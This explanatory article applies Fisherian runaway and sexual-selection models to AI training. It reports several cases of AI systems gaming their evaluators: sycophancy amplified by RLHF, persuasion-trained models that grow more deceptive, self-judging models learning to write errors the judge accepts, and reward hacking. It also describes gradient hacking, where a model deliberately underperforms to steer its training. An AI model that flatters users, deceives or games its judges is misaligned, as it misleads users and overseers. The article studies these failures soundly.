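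The change in hint-copying calculated with the Price equation differed from the measured change by less than 0.016, averaged over the three seeds, on a scale where 1 means that the model always copies the hint. This close fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the equation is an identity. The calculation also needs the model's probabilities after each update, so it cannot forecast the next change. The experiment does show that about a thousand sampled answers per update for each set of hints are enough to track a trait that is not part of the reward.

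#### Traits inside the network

A second experiment trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B-Base, on school word problems. The team tracked 15 features of its internal activity, extracted with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's activity into many separate components. Before training, five features were more active when the model's answers were right, five were more active when they were wrong, and five were neutral.

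Features in the first group generally became more active and those in the second less active. Most of this change happened in the first three to five of the 20 updates, but accuracy kept rising after that. When the team froze the layers that produced the features, so that transmission was zero, predicted and measured changes correlated at 0.98.

When every layer could change, transmission could outweigh selection. In all three runs, selection raised one feature by about 0.10 over the first three updates while transmission lowered it by about 0.15. Someone who saw only the net fall might have concluded that training disfavoured the feature.

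### Tails, preferences and floppy ears

Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if training changes its frequency even though the reward does not explicitly target it. Their main illustration is the widowbird's tail, which they describe as correlated with success without causing it, although Andersson's experiment showed that the tail itself increased males' mating success.

The preference in Lande's model is a better match, since it changes only through B, which links it to the tail. Soubki and colleagues also mention the silver foxes that Dmitry Belyaev bred for tameness from 1959. Within a few generations the foxes had floppy ears and spotted coats, though nobody had selected them for their ears.

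By this standard, following hints is more like a tail, which is selected directly, than a floppy ear, which is a by-product. Copying a usually correct hint makes an answer more likely to be right, so on average the reward favoured copying itself. A simulation gives a clearer example of a by-product. The team gave each of 8,192 prompt and answer pairs a hidden quality and a label, and only quality affected the reward. Training made the label more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was negative.

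Unlike Lande's preference, the label has no effect on what brings success, so it can ride along with quality but cannot start a runaway.

### Goblins

One of OpenAI's rewards led its models to use goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors, a trait that looks about as arbitrary as any in biology. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025.

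Much of this came from an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. Per response, goblins were nearly 80 times as common there as elsewhere. OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for playful, nerdy style. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets it checked, this reward scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

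During training, creature words also became more common in answers without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same proportion, although the reward applied only with those instructions. The judge rewarded the goblin as an ornament in Nerdy answers, and it hitchhiked into the others. OpenAI then found many creature words among the example answers it had used to train GPT-5.5, so the habit could also pass from one model to the next by imitation.

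OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training by then, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress the goblins in Codex, its coding tool.

### How raters' bias grows into sycophancy

A model that agrees with its user's mistakes can do harm. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) examine this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the judge is a reward model trained on people's choices between answers. They show that whether training makes agreement more or less common depends on the covariance, across the original model's answers, between endorsing the user's belief and the learned reward. To a first approximation, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the others, and rarer if they have a lower one.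 For example, if 40 per cent of answers agree and they score 0.5 higher on average, the covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12, so training makes agreement more common.

A modest bias among raters can become a very strong habit. Reward models usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' rewards. Suppose that, with two equally good answers, raters pick the one that agrees with the user 60 per cent of the time. The reward model then gives agreement an extra ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. If training maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/k) and rescales, where k is the weight of the penalty. With k = 0.1, the odds of agreement rise about 58-fold. A model that agreed half the time would end up agreeing 98 per cent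 of the time, although raters preferred agreement only 60 per cent of the time.

The outcome stays at 98 per cent if the judge and the penalty stay the same. Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps were common in their computational experiments and changed behaviour in every configuration they considered. They also derived a correction that reduces the reward for agreement just enough to stop agreement from increasing, while keeping the policy as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce.

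### What reward models like

A reward model can also score answers higher for features that people do not prefer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five such features by rewriting answers to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else the same. They gave the resulting pairs to four reward models and to three language models acting as judges. For each feature, three people also judged each of 100 pairs.

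The reward models chose the more structured version 89.5 per cent of the time and the longer one 60.1 per cent of the time. People may like lists too, so these figures alone do not show a fault. For structure, the models' choices differed from the majority human choice in only about 15 per cent of pairs, the lowest rate for any feature. The rate was above 50 per cent for jargon and vagueness, and 39.4 per cent overall.

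People favoured flattering answers about 50 per cent of the time, and reward models favoured them about as often. The language models used as judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, favoured them about 75 to 85 per cent of the time.

Some of these preferences probably come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training set, people chose the structured answer 65.5 per cent of the time when only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time when only one had jargon. Structure and jargon may have been more common in better answers, in which case a reward model could learn to score those features instead of quality. In the rewritten pairs, which separated the features from quality, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices.

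Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained reward models on additional pairs in which the exaggerated answer was the worse one. The models' disagreement with people fell only from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and their overall performance on a standard test changed little.

### Competing for a simulated audience

Biased judges matter most when someone profits from pleasing them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over customers, voters and social media users. For each task, they used 1,024 real product descriptions, candidate biographies or news articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

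The audience was a third model, GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 people with different biographies. Each simulated person read two messages about the same item, wrote down some thoughts and chose one of the messages. El and Zou used these responses in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience chose and the reasoning that led to it. In text feedback, it also learned to predict each audience member's thoughts.

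The trained models beat their untrained versions in 50.1 to 57.5 per cent of contests. GPT-4o then checked the messages for several problems. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem.

| Model | Task and problem | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| Qwen | Elections: populism | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
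| Qwen | Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| Qwen | Social media: unsafe encouragement | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| Qwen | Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| Llama | Sales: misrepresentation | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Llama | Elections: populism | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Llama | Elections: disinformation | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Llama | Social media: unsafe encouragement | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
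| Llama | Social media: disinformation | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |

El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but the problems became more common in nine of the ten rows. One sales pitch described a watch case as "silicone", a material the product description never mentioned.

The study's best-known figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, is Qwen's change on social media from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, or about three more posts in every hundred. The abstract also pairs some results that do not belong together. It sets a 6.3 per cent gain in sales, from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, beside a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, from Llama with text feedback. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation and populism.

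#### Did deception win the contests?

Misrepresentation can explain very little of the sales success reported by El and Zou, who describe models that lose honesty as they gain an audience. With text feedback, Llama won 55.9 per cent of sales contests, a gain of 5.9 percentage points, while misleading pitches became only 0.32 points more common. Even if each additional misleading pitch turned an even contest into a certain win, this would add only 0.16 points to the win rate. Unless the check missed most of the deception, it was largely a by-product of a more persuasive style, and so more like a hitchhiking trait than an ornament. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading after rejection fine-tuning, although its share of wins barely rose.

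Llama's social media posts are the clearest exception. Both kinds of training increased their engagement, but disinformation fell from 7.78 per cent to 6.64 per cent with one and 5.53 per cent with the other. This is consistent with the Price equation, because the result depends on whether false posts were more or less popular than true ones among those the model already tended to write. Llama began with far more disinformation than Qwen, and some of it may have been unappealing.

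The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biography. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, by averages of 19 and 18 per cent relative to the untrained models. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6 per cent.

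Real people, like the simulated customers, preferred pitches from the Llama model trained with text feedback to those from the untrained version. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, which is almost exactly the rate in the simulation. Chance would produce such a result less than twice in 10,000 tries. The result covers one model and one task, and it does not show that buyers would still be pleased after the product arrived. El and Zou suggest that training on real people's feedback might produce less deception, because people can use outside knowledge to penalise false claims.

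### A chatbot tuned for voters

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one, and the site ranks chatbots by these votes. When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, in an announcement quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*. The version of Maverick that people could download was a different one.

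LMArena, which ran the site, said Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) found that the model's answers in them were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favor similar traits, namely length and structure. The version Meta had released did much worse when LMArena added it, and a user quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* found it in 32nd place.

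Meta's entry did not clearly break the rules. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the ranking site did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". Voters did prefer its answers, but the ranking was a poor guide for people choosing a model to download, because they could not get the version that was ranked.

A provider can also climb the ranking without improving its model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that one provider, which The Decoder identifies as Meta, tested 27 private variants, and that providers could choose which scores to publish. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and chance gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that any provider may test as many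 variants as the site has capacity for. This makes the opportunity more equal, but the highest of many scores will still be too high on average.

In April 2025, LMArena, now called Arena, promised to update its policies. The April 30, 2026 version of its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, limits the ranking to models that are generally available to the public. People can therefore get the models they see in the ranking, but a company can still tune a public model to please the voters. Arena has also begun to score things that do not depend on taste. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a measure of how often a model's command-line instructions fail.

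## Learning systems whose judge changes with them

Training with a fixed judge can make a model very sycophantic, but the judge's preference for sycophancy does not strengthen as the model changes. A runaway process requires a judge whose standards shift toward the outputs the judge has already favoured, with no outside check strong enough to restrain that shift.

Suppose a chatbot's answers average 100 words, its judge scores 120-word answers highest, and each round of training moves the average halfway to the top-scoring length. The first round lengthens the answers by 10 words. If the top-scoring length rises by half as much each round, it goes to 125, the gap shrinks from 20 words to 15, and both lengths eventually settle at 140. If it rises by one and a half times as much, it goes to 135, the gap widens to 25 words, and the answers lengthen by more each round.

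This is Lande's stability condition without survival selection. The wider correspondence between Lande's model and machine learning is an inference, not an established result:

| Lande's model | Learning system |
|---|---|
| Average tail length, z | Average amount of a trait in the outputs |
| Average preferred length, y | Amount of the trait that the judge scores highest |
| Genetic variance of tails, G | Variation among outputs that training can act on |
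| Genetic covariance, B | Shared parameters or training data, through which a change in the outputs also shifts the judge |
| Survival selection | Checks against facts, tests, tasks or real data |

Sharing parameters between a system and its judge comes closest to B, because a single update then changes both the outputs and the judgement, though not necessarily in the same direction. A judge that habituates to the outputs it receives is more like Bailey and Moore's crickets, whose preferences depend on the males they have met. Outside checks resemble survival selection only if the judge cannot change them.

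### Retraining on what users choose

Image generators often offer several pictures for each request, and the ones that users pick can end up in the training data of later models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) models this loop with users whose taste never changes. If users choose among many candidates, each round multiplies a picture's probability by e^r, where r is its reward, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. If pictures of planes start at 10 per cent of the total and have a reward 1 higher than the rest, their odds grow 2.7-fold per round, and they make up 94 per cent after five rounds.

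Ferbach and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 pictures, kept 2,500 and retrained the generator on them. When they favoured pictures that a classifier labelled as planes, planes became dominant within ten rounds. Favouring the pictures the classifier was most confident about, whatever their class, also made the classes increasingly unequal in size. When they retrained on two real photographs for every selected picture, the classes stayed roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

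Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let the users' taste change too. After each round, their taste moves slightly towards the new model's average picture. In theory, the system can settle on any single kind of picture, depending on where it starts. In the experiment, when users initially preferred planes, the share of planes among the pictures rose from about 10 per cent to more than 95 per cent in 20 rounds. Cats took over when users initially preferred cats.

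The experiment hardly tests for a runaway, although the result looks like one. The users wanted only planes from the start, and their taste shifted by just 1 per cent per round, so at least 82 per cent of the original preference remained at the end. A fixed preference for planes would have produced almost the same result. The takeover still happened when Wei's team varied how fast taste changed. A better test would start with users who barely preferred planes and check whether exposure made that preference decisive.

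Real photographs again prevented the takeover. When they made up 90 per cent of each training set, the classes stayed close to equal whatever users initially preferred. With half real and half selected pictures, four of the classes that users did not initially prefer still made up 6 to 8 per cent each after 20 rounds, compared with 10 per cent in an even mix.

The team's proofs are much narrower. If the kinds of picture share no features, the proof of a takeover applies only to a kind that already makes up more than 87.5 per cent of the outputs. At the experiment's settings, the proof that real data leads to a single outcome applies only if selected pictures make up less than about one ten-billionth of the training data. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this second limit is conservative, and the evidence for realistic mixtures comes from the experiments.

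Real data may also protect less well against users who choose maliciously, since *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that adding a limited amount was not enough. It is also uncertain how readily people's tastes follow what they see. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes a feedback loop between language models and their users' opinions, and compares it to the echo chambers that recommendation systems may create. But it notes that studies of echo chambers have produced conflicting results, which systematic reviews have not resolved.

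### Models that score themselves

The simplest judge that changes with the policy is the policy itself. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses training in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. Suppose a model gives one answer 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, and each round multiplies an answer's probability by e raised to its reward. The first answer's odds are then squared every round:

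| Round | Judge fixed at the start | Judge updated every round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 69% | 69% |
| 2 | 77% | 84% |
| 3 | 84% | 96% |
| 4 | 88% | 99.8% |

The logarithm of the odds grows by the same amount each round if the judge is fixed, but doubles each round if the judge is updated, which is the exponential growth that Fisher expected. This is the clearest runaway among these examples. Training with an updated judge makes the model more reliable if the answer that starts ahead is usually correct, but a wrong answer that starts ahead wins just as quickly.

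Self-judging can also fail without any change in the judge's standards. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Zhou trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on school mathematics problems. The model wrote answers, judged them without seeing the correct solutions, and learned to favour the ones it had accepted. Zhou used an answer format that suppressed reasoning, which kept accuracy low. The share of answers that passed rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the correct share stayed at about 20 per cent.

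A frozen copy of the original judge accepted 65 per cent of the model's wrong answers from before training and 89 per cent of those from after it. The model had therefore learned to write errors that the original judge was more likely to accept. Judges from other model families were also more likely to accept the new errors, and a panel that required three families to agree accepted 55 per cent of them. This is closer to exploiting a sensory bias than to a runaway, because the frozen judge's preferences did not change.

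The problem is smaller when the model is wrong less often, because a judge that accepts every answer overestimates accuracy by the share of answers that are wrong. When Zhou let the model reason, it was right 84 per cent of the time, and the judge's pass rate was only about 9 percentage points higher. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, the judge slightly underestimated accuracy.

Two changes prevented the failure. The first was to reward answers that matched the known solution, which improved accuracy by about 3 percentage points without inflating the judge's scores. The second needed no known solutions and required the judge to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging. This cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72 per cent to about 1 per cent. Telling the judge to work the problem out again had not helped. The judge's own answer can serve as an outside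 check because the answer under review has not influenced it.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a more successful case, in which a model also judged its own judgements and learned from the results. Without new human feedback, its scores came to agree more closely with people's. But the method needed a special control to prevent a "length explosion" in the answers, which suggests that a judge can become more accurate overall and still encourage an ornament such as length.

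### Judges that learn from the policy's outputs

Developers can also keep the judge separate and retrain it regularly on the policy's latest answers, which should help it assess kinds of answer it has not seen before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, recommends this but warns that the policy and judge may converge on a way of gaming the reward that is harder to detect.

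Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study how this can happen. Today's answers affect tomorrow's reward model, but ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed. The policy moves toward answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those answers can reinforce the errors. The proposed correction takes account of how retraining changes the reward model's scores. In a simple version, an answer's corrected reward is

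r(new) + γ[r(new) − r(old)]

where r(old) and r(new) are the scores before and after the latest retraining, and γ sets the strength of the correction. If retraining lowers an answer's score from 8 to 7 and γ is 2, the corrected reward is 5. A falling score suggests that the reward model had overrated the answer.

In a simulation with a known best action, ordinary training first approached that action and then drifted away, while corrected training reached it. Drift was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. The reward model learned from true scores throughout, so the drift did not come from it learning to favor whatever it had already chosen. The simulation shows that correct labels do not always prevent drift if the reward model cannot learn what they imply.

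Gauthier and colleagues then trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama for 500 rounds, using a frozen copy of Llama to stand in for human preferences. Another model compared its answers to 817 test questions with those from ordinary training. Excluding ties, a version that used the frozen copy when choosing answers won 63 per cent of the comparisons, while one that used only changes in the reward model's scores won 55 per cent. The 55 per cent result is better evidence for the correction itself, because the first version had extra information about which answers were preferred.

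#### Training together without drift

In *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), a Challenger invents difficult tasks, a Solver answers them and a Judge scores the answers. All three keep learning. The Judge learns from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it, never from its own scores. In one kind of pair, the Solver's answer ranks above the Challenger's, since only the Solver has trained to answer well. In the other, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller tasks ranks above one written in one go.

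J-Zero improved through at least ten rounds, while the comparison methods began to get worse after two. It beat an alternative method by 4.2 points on average on tasks with checkable answers and by 8.0 points on other tasks. The Judge began as an existing reward model, so the system did not develop its standards from scratch. Assembled answers may also tend to be longer, which could teach the Judge to prefer length. Even so, these results are good evidence that a judge can change along with a policy for some time without obvious drift.

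Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*, use one set of parameters both to write research reports and to choose the criteria for scoring them, so their system has the closest counterpart to B. A fixed program limits which criteria the system may choose, the system retrieves evidence to check claims, and a penalty keeps it close to a reference model. Report quality improved consistently. However, the part that chooses criteria earns its reward when several reports on the same question reach similar conclusions, and the evidence checks are essential because those reports could all agree on something false.

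Real examples can anchor the judge when no simple test exists. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), a judge learns to tell a generator's text from real samples while the generator learns to fool it. On a task based on grant applications, the generator's success fluctuated but repeatedly recovered. This contest resembles sexual conflict more than Fisher's process, because the judge gains by becoming harder to fool. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) instead bases part of the reward on fixed rules, which a biased judge cannot influence.

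### A taste that models share

A judge model from a different company may not be an independent check. Laurito and colleagues, in *AI-AI Bias* (2024), found that language models tend to favour text written by language models. They had five models describe 109 products, 100 research abstracts and 250 films, then asked the same models to choose between these descriptions and human ones, presented in both orders. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77 to 95 per cent of the time, while people did so 36 per cent of the time.

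Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of these choices to see whether models favoured their own writing over that of other models. The average advantage for a model's own writing was 1.9 percentage points (95 per cent interval −0.8 to 4.6), after adjusting for how attractive each writer's text was and how much each judge liked machine text. A small advantage is possible, but the models' shared taste for machine-written text is far larger. On other tasks, however, *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with those of people and unrelated judges, and found that most judges favoured answers from their own model or model family.

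If developers used model judges to select training data, a shared taste for machine-like style could make that style more common in later models, even if no judge preferred its own text. But Laurito and colleagues measured the taste at only one time, so their results do not show that it grows stronger as models learn from selected text.

### Eicher's simulated population

The value of an outside check depends on what it measures. Eicher (2026) simulated this in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, treating each model as a collection of "beliefs". Each belief has a test score, which affects whether the model has descendants, and a separate true value, which is its effect on the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but does harm. The simulation contains no real language models, so its numbers follow from its assumptions and are not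 measurements of AI.

Let ρ be the correlation between test score and true value. If both follow a bell curve centred on zero, the initial share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

The share of deceptive beliefs is 25 per cent when ρ is 0, 10 per cent when it is 0.8 and zero when it is 1. Selection with ρ at 0 raised the average share to 35 per cent and left the average true value close to zero. With ρ at 1, there were no deceptive beliefs and the average true value was 0.40. Final test scores were almost the same in both cases, so they did not reveal this difference.

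Eicher then tried ways to improve the outcome in a population with separate groups of good, neutral and deceptive beliefs. Replacing test questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the average true value by 0.06 on its own. Gradually raising ρ, which represents improving the evaluator, reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points. Test scores fell and true value seemed to rise, though the evidence for the rise was borderline. Combining both changes with random mutation reduced the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value by 0.12, with no clear change in test scores.

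The evaluator matters because a belief's true value affects selection only through its correlation with the test score. New questions cannot help much if they reward the same misleading signal. Mutation supplies new beliefs, which a better evaluator can then select. But Eicher did not test these three changes in pairs, so the combined result does not show that all of them were necessary. Eicher also assumes that the evaluator improves, whereas in a runaway its standards would follow the beliefs it had selected.

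### Is a runaway gradient hacking?

Ryan Kidd's 2022 essay *Is Fisherian runaway gradient hacking?* concludes that it is not. Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts their parameters in the direction that improves the score. In gradient hacking, a model with its own goals would deliberately steer this process, for example by performing worse whenever an update threatened those goals. Peacocks and peahens do not deliberately steer evolution, and Fisher's process can exaggerate a trait that nobody chose for a purpose.

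Kidd instead sees runaway as a case of path dependence, in which early steps determine where a search ends up. Peahens may first use a long tail as an easy sign of a healthy male, and once that preference is common, males with shorter tails lose matings. Gradient descent also takes small steps from its current position, so Kidd suggests it might get stuck with a poor substitute for the intended goal without any deliberate steering. The essay recommends making the outside pressure stronger than the pressure toward the substitute. Stronger survival selection does make a runaway harder in Lande's model.

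Kidd acknowledges that evolution is probably noisier than gradient descent and more likely to get stuck. Kidd also notes that gradient descent has no population. That difference matters more for a model's parameters than for its answers, which Soubki and colleagues treat as a population.

One commenter questioned whether runaway involves positive feedback. The commenter argued that if most females prefer a certain tail length, a female does best to have sons with tails of that length, or slightly shorter ones that help them survive, so preferences should move back toward the survival optimum. But in Lande's model, a preference can spread through its genetic link with the ornament even if it isn't the best choice for an individual female. The objection is stronger when being choosy lowers a female's fitness, as in Day's model.

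Another commenter argued that a peahen should choose a long-tailed male for the sake of her daughters, who inherit his ability to survive but do not grow the tail. The tail would then be a useful guide to that ability rather than a misleading substitute for it. As with Zahavi's handicap, this works only if a long tail reduces weak males' survival by a larger proportion than strong males'.

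## Agents that compete directly with each other

Two programs can also train against each other without a judge, under rules that determine who wins. Unlike the sales pitches that competed for a simulated audience, a move in such a game only has to beat the rival. It doesn't need to be useful anywhere else, much as antlers can help a stag simply by defeating other males.

### Why winning half the games means little

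An agent in self-play usually wins about half its games, because its opponent is similar to it. Suppose skill is a single number, and an agent's chance of winning depends only on the difference between its skill and its opponent's. Two agents with skill 1 then win equally often against each other, and so do two agents with skill 10. If both agents improve or get worse by the same amount, the win rate stays the same.

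Skill often can't be reduced to one number. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent whose rival favours rock learns to play paper. The rival then learns to play scissors, and the first agent switches to rock. Both keep adapting, but neither gets better at the game. Researchers have to test agents on something other than each other to find out whether they are improving, repeating the same cycle of strategies or getting worse.

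### Territory Paint Wars

*Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) describes an agent that got much worse while its record against its training partner stayed even. The two agents, Pink and Green, play on a 10-by-10 grid of tiles. At each of 250 steps, an agent either moves one tile and paints the tile it lands on, or locks its current tile so that its opponent can't repaint it. The agent with more tiles at the end wins. The game is fair, since two players that moved at random each won half of 1,000 games.

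Pink and Green were separate neural networks that started with no knowledge of the game and trained at the same time. Singh first fixed five errors in an earlier version, whose agent won only 26.8 per cent of its games against a random player. After the fixes, Pink won 73.5 per cent of its games against a random player at 8,000 training games, but only 21.6 per cent by 12,000. At that point it still won about half its games against Green.

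Each agent adapted to the other's habits and lost the ability to handle different play, which Singh calls competitive overfitting. Singh also describes the outcome as an equilibrium between two specialised agents, but that can't be right if the aim is to win. In a fair game like this one, a player at equilibrium would win at least half its games against any opponent, counting a draw as half a win. Pink did not meet that standard, because Green could have won most of their games by moving at random.

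The rewards may have contributed to the collapse. An agent earned 0.1 for each tile it gained, 0.5 for each tile it locked, and 1 for winning. Total rewards were usually between 5 and 30, so winning added little to the total, and an agent could earn a lot by locking tiles even in a game it lost.

To fix this, Singh replaced Green with a random player in a fifth of the training games. In ten runs with this change, Pink won an average of 77.1 per cent of its games against a random player, with a range of 55.7 to 93.9 per cent. Pink's win rate in training was still a poor predictor of its win rate against a random player. In one run, it won 49.9 per cent of its training games and 84.8 per cent of its games against the random player. In another, it won 56.1 and 55.7 per cent respectively.

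The collapse happened in a single run, so we don't know how common it is. The improved agents had also played about 2,400 training games against the same kind of random player they were later tested against, so they might do no better against other opponents. Mixing in random games was not always enough, either. Pink won only 9.6 per cent of its test games when Singh removed the method that gives early moves proper credit, and 12.6 per cent when he stopped scaling the network's inputs to a common range. During the run with unscaled inputs, Pink had been winning 97 to 100 per cent of its recent training games.

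### Hide-and-seek

Competition can also produce skills that look more useful. In a 2019 OpenAI experiment, simulated hiders and seekers trained against each other in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders learned to build shelters, seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and hiders then learned to lock the ramps away first, although they were not rewarded for using tools. The shelters and ramps would have worked in a real room, but other tricks that helped the agents win depended on flaws in the simulated physics. Seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, and hiders found a way to push ramps out of the arena.

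### From games to reasoning tests

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three short text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker (a very simple poker game) and a negotiation over goods that the two players value differently. Each model played both sides and was rewarded only for the result. After 400 updates, they tested the models on eight question sets, six in mathematics and two in science and general knowledge. As a control, they also trained models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table gives average scores.

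| Starting model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play improved every model. The first three, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the last two gained only 2.0 and 1.4. Part of the large gains may therefore come from abilities the models already had, which other kinds of training would also have brought out.

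None of this improvement would have been visible in the models' win rates. The self-play model won 52.3 per cent of its games against a version of itself from 16 updates earlier when tested early in training, and 50.9 per cent near the end. Pink's record against Green was about as even while Pink was getting worse.

#### When the reasoning disappeared

Self-play also made models worse at reasoning unless Liu and colleagues corrected for which side they played. Moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe, so a win may owe more to the side than to the moves. The correction keeps a running average, b, of the results for each side of each game and subtracts it from the latest result, R:

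A = R − b

R is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If the first player averages 0.4, subtracting that average makes a win for the first player count as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. If the second player averages −0.4, a win for the second player counts as 1.4.

Without the correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing within the first 200 updates, and it often gave only a move, such as "bet". Its average score on the reasoning tests fell from 44 to 40 per cent, whereas with the correction it rose from 40 to 47 per cent. Liu and colleagues blame noise in the training signal. The games may also be simple enough that a model can play almost as well without written reasoning, in which case rewarding wins would do little to preserve it.

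#### Adding a cooperative game

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) took Qwen3-4B, a model that could already reason well, and trained it on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker and a small version of Hanabi, a card game in which players cooperate by giving each other hints. They then tested it on seven sets of mathematics and knowledge questions, which it answered alone, in debate with copies of itself, and in cooperation with copies of itself.

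| Training | Alone | Debating | Cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.74 | 72.45 | 79.14 |
| SPIRAL's method | 63.75 | 73.41 | 80.05 |
| Tic-tac-toe only | 63.54 | 75.01 | 80.15 |
| Kuhn Poker only | 61.38 | 74.54 | 81.54 |
| Hanabi only | 62.05 | 73.70 | 81.54 |
| All three games | 62.79 | 75.96 | 82.15 |

Training on all three games gave the best results when copies of the model worked in groups, but not when it worked alone. Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive games teach skills for debate and cooperative games teach skills for teamwork. The table only partly supports this, because the model trained only on poker did as well at teamwork as the one trained only on Hanabi. Some of the largest gains are also differences of only a few questions. The ten-point gain on a mathematics competition, for example, was three questions out of 30.

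#### Rewarding reasoning that could transfer

A model can win a game with a rule of thumb that is useless elsewhere, such as "King beats Queen". Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, therefore added a judge to SPIRAL's three games. GPT-4 scored how well the reasoning in each game would apply to other problems (φ, from 0 to 1) and whether it developed over the game (ψ, from −1 to 1). The reward became

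Aφ + 0.2ψ

where A is the corrected result of the game. If A is 0.6, φ is 0.5 and ψ is 1, the reward is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

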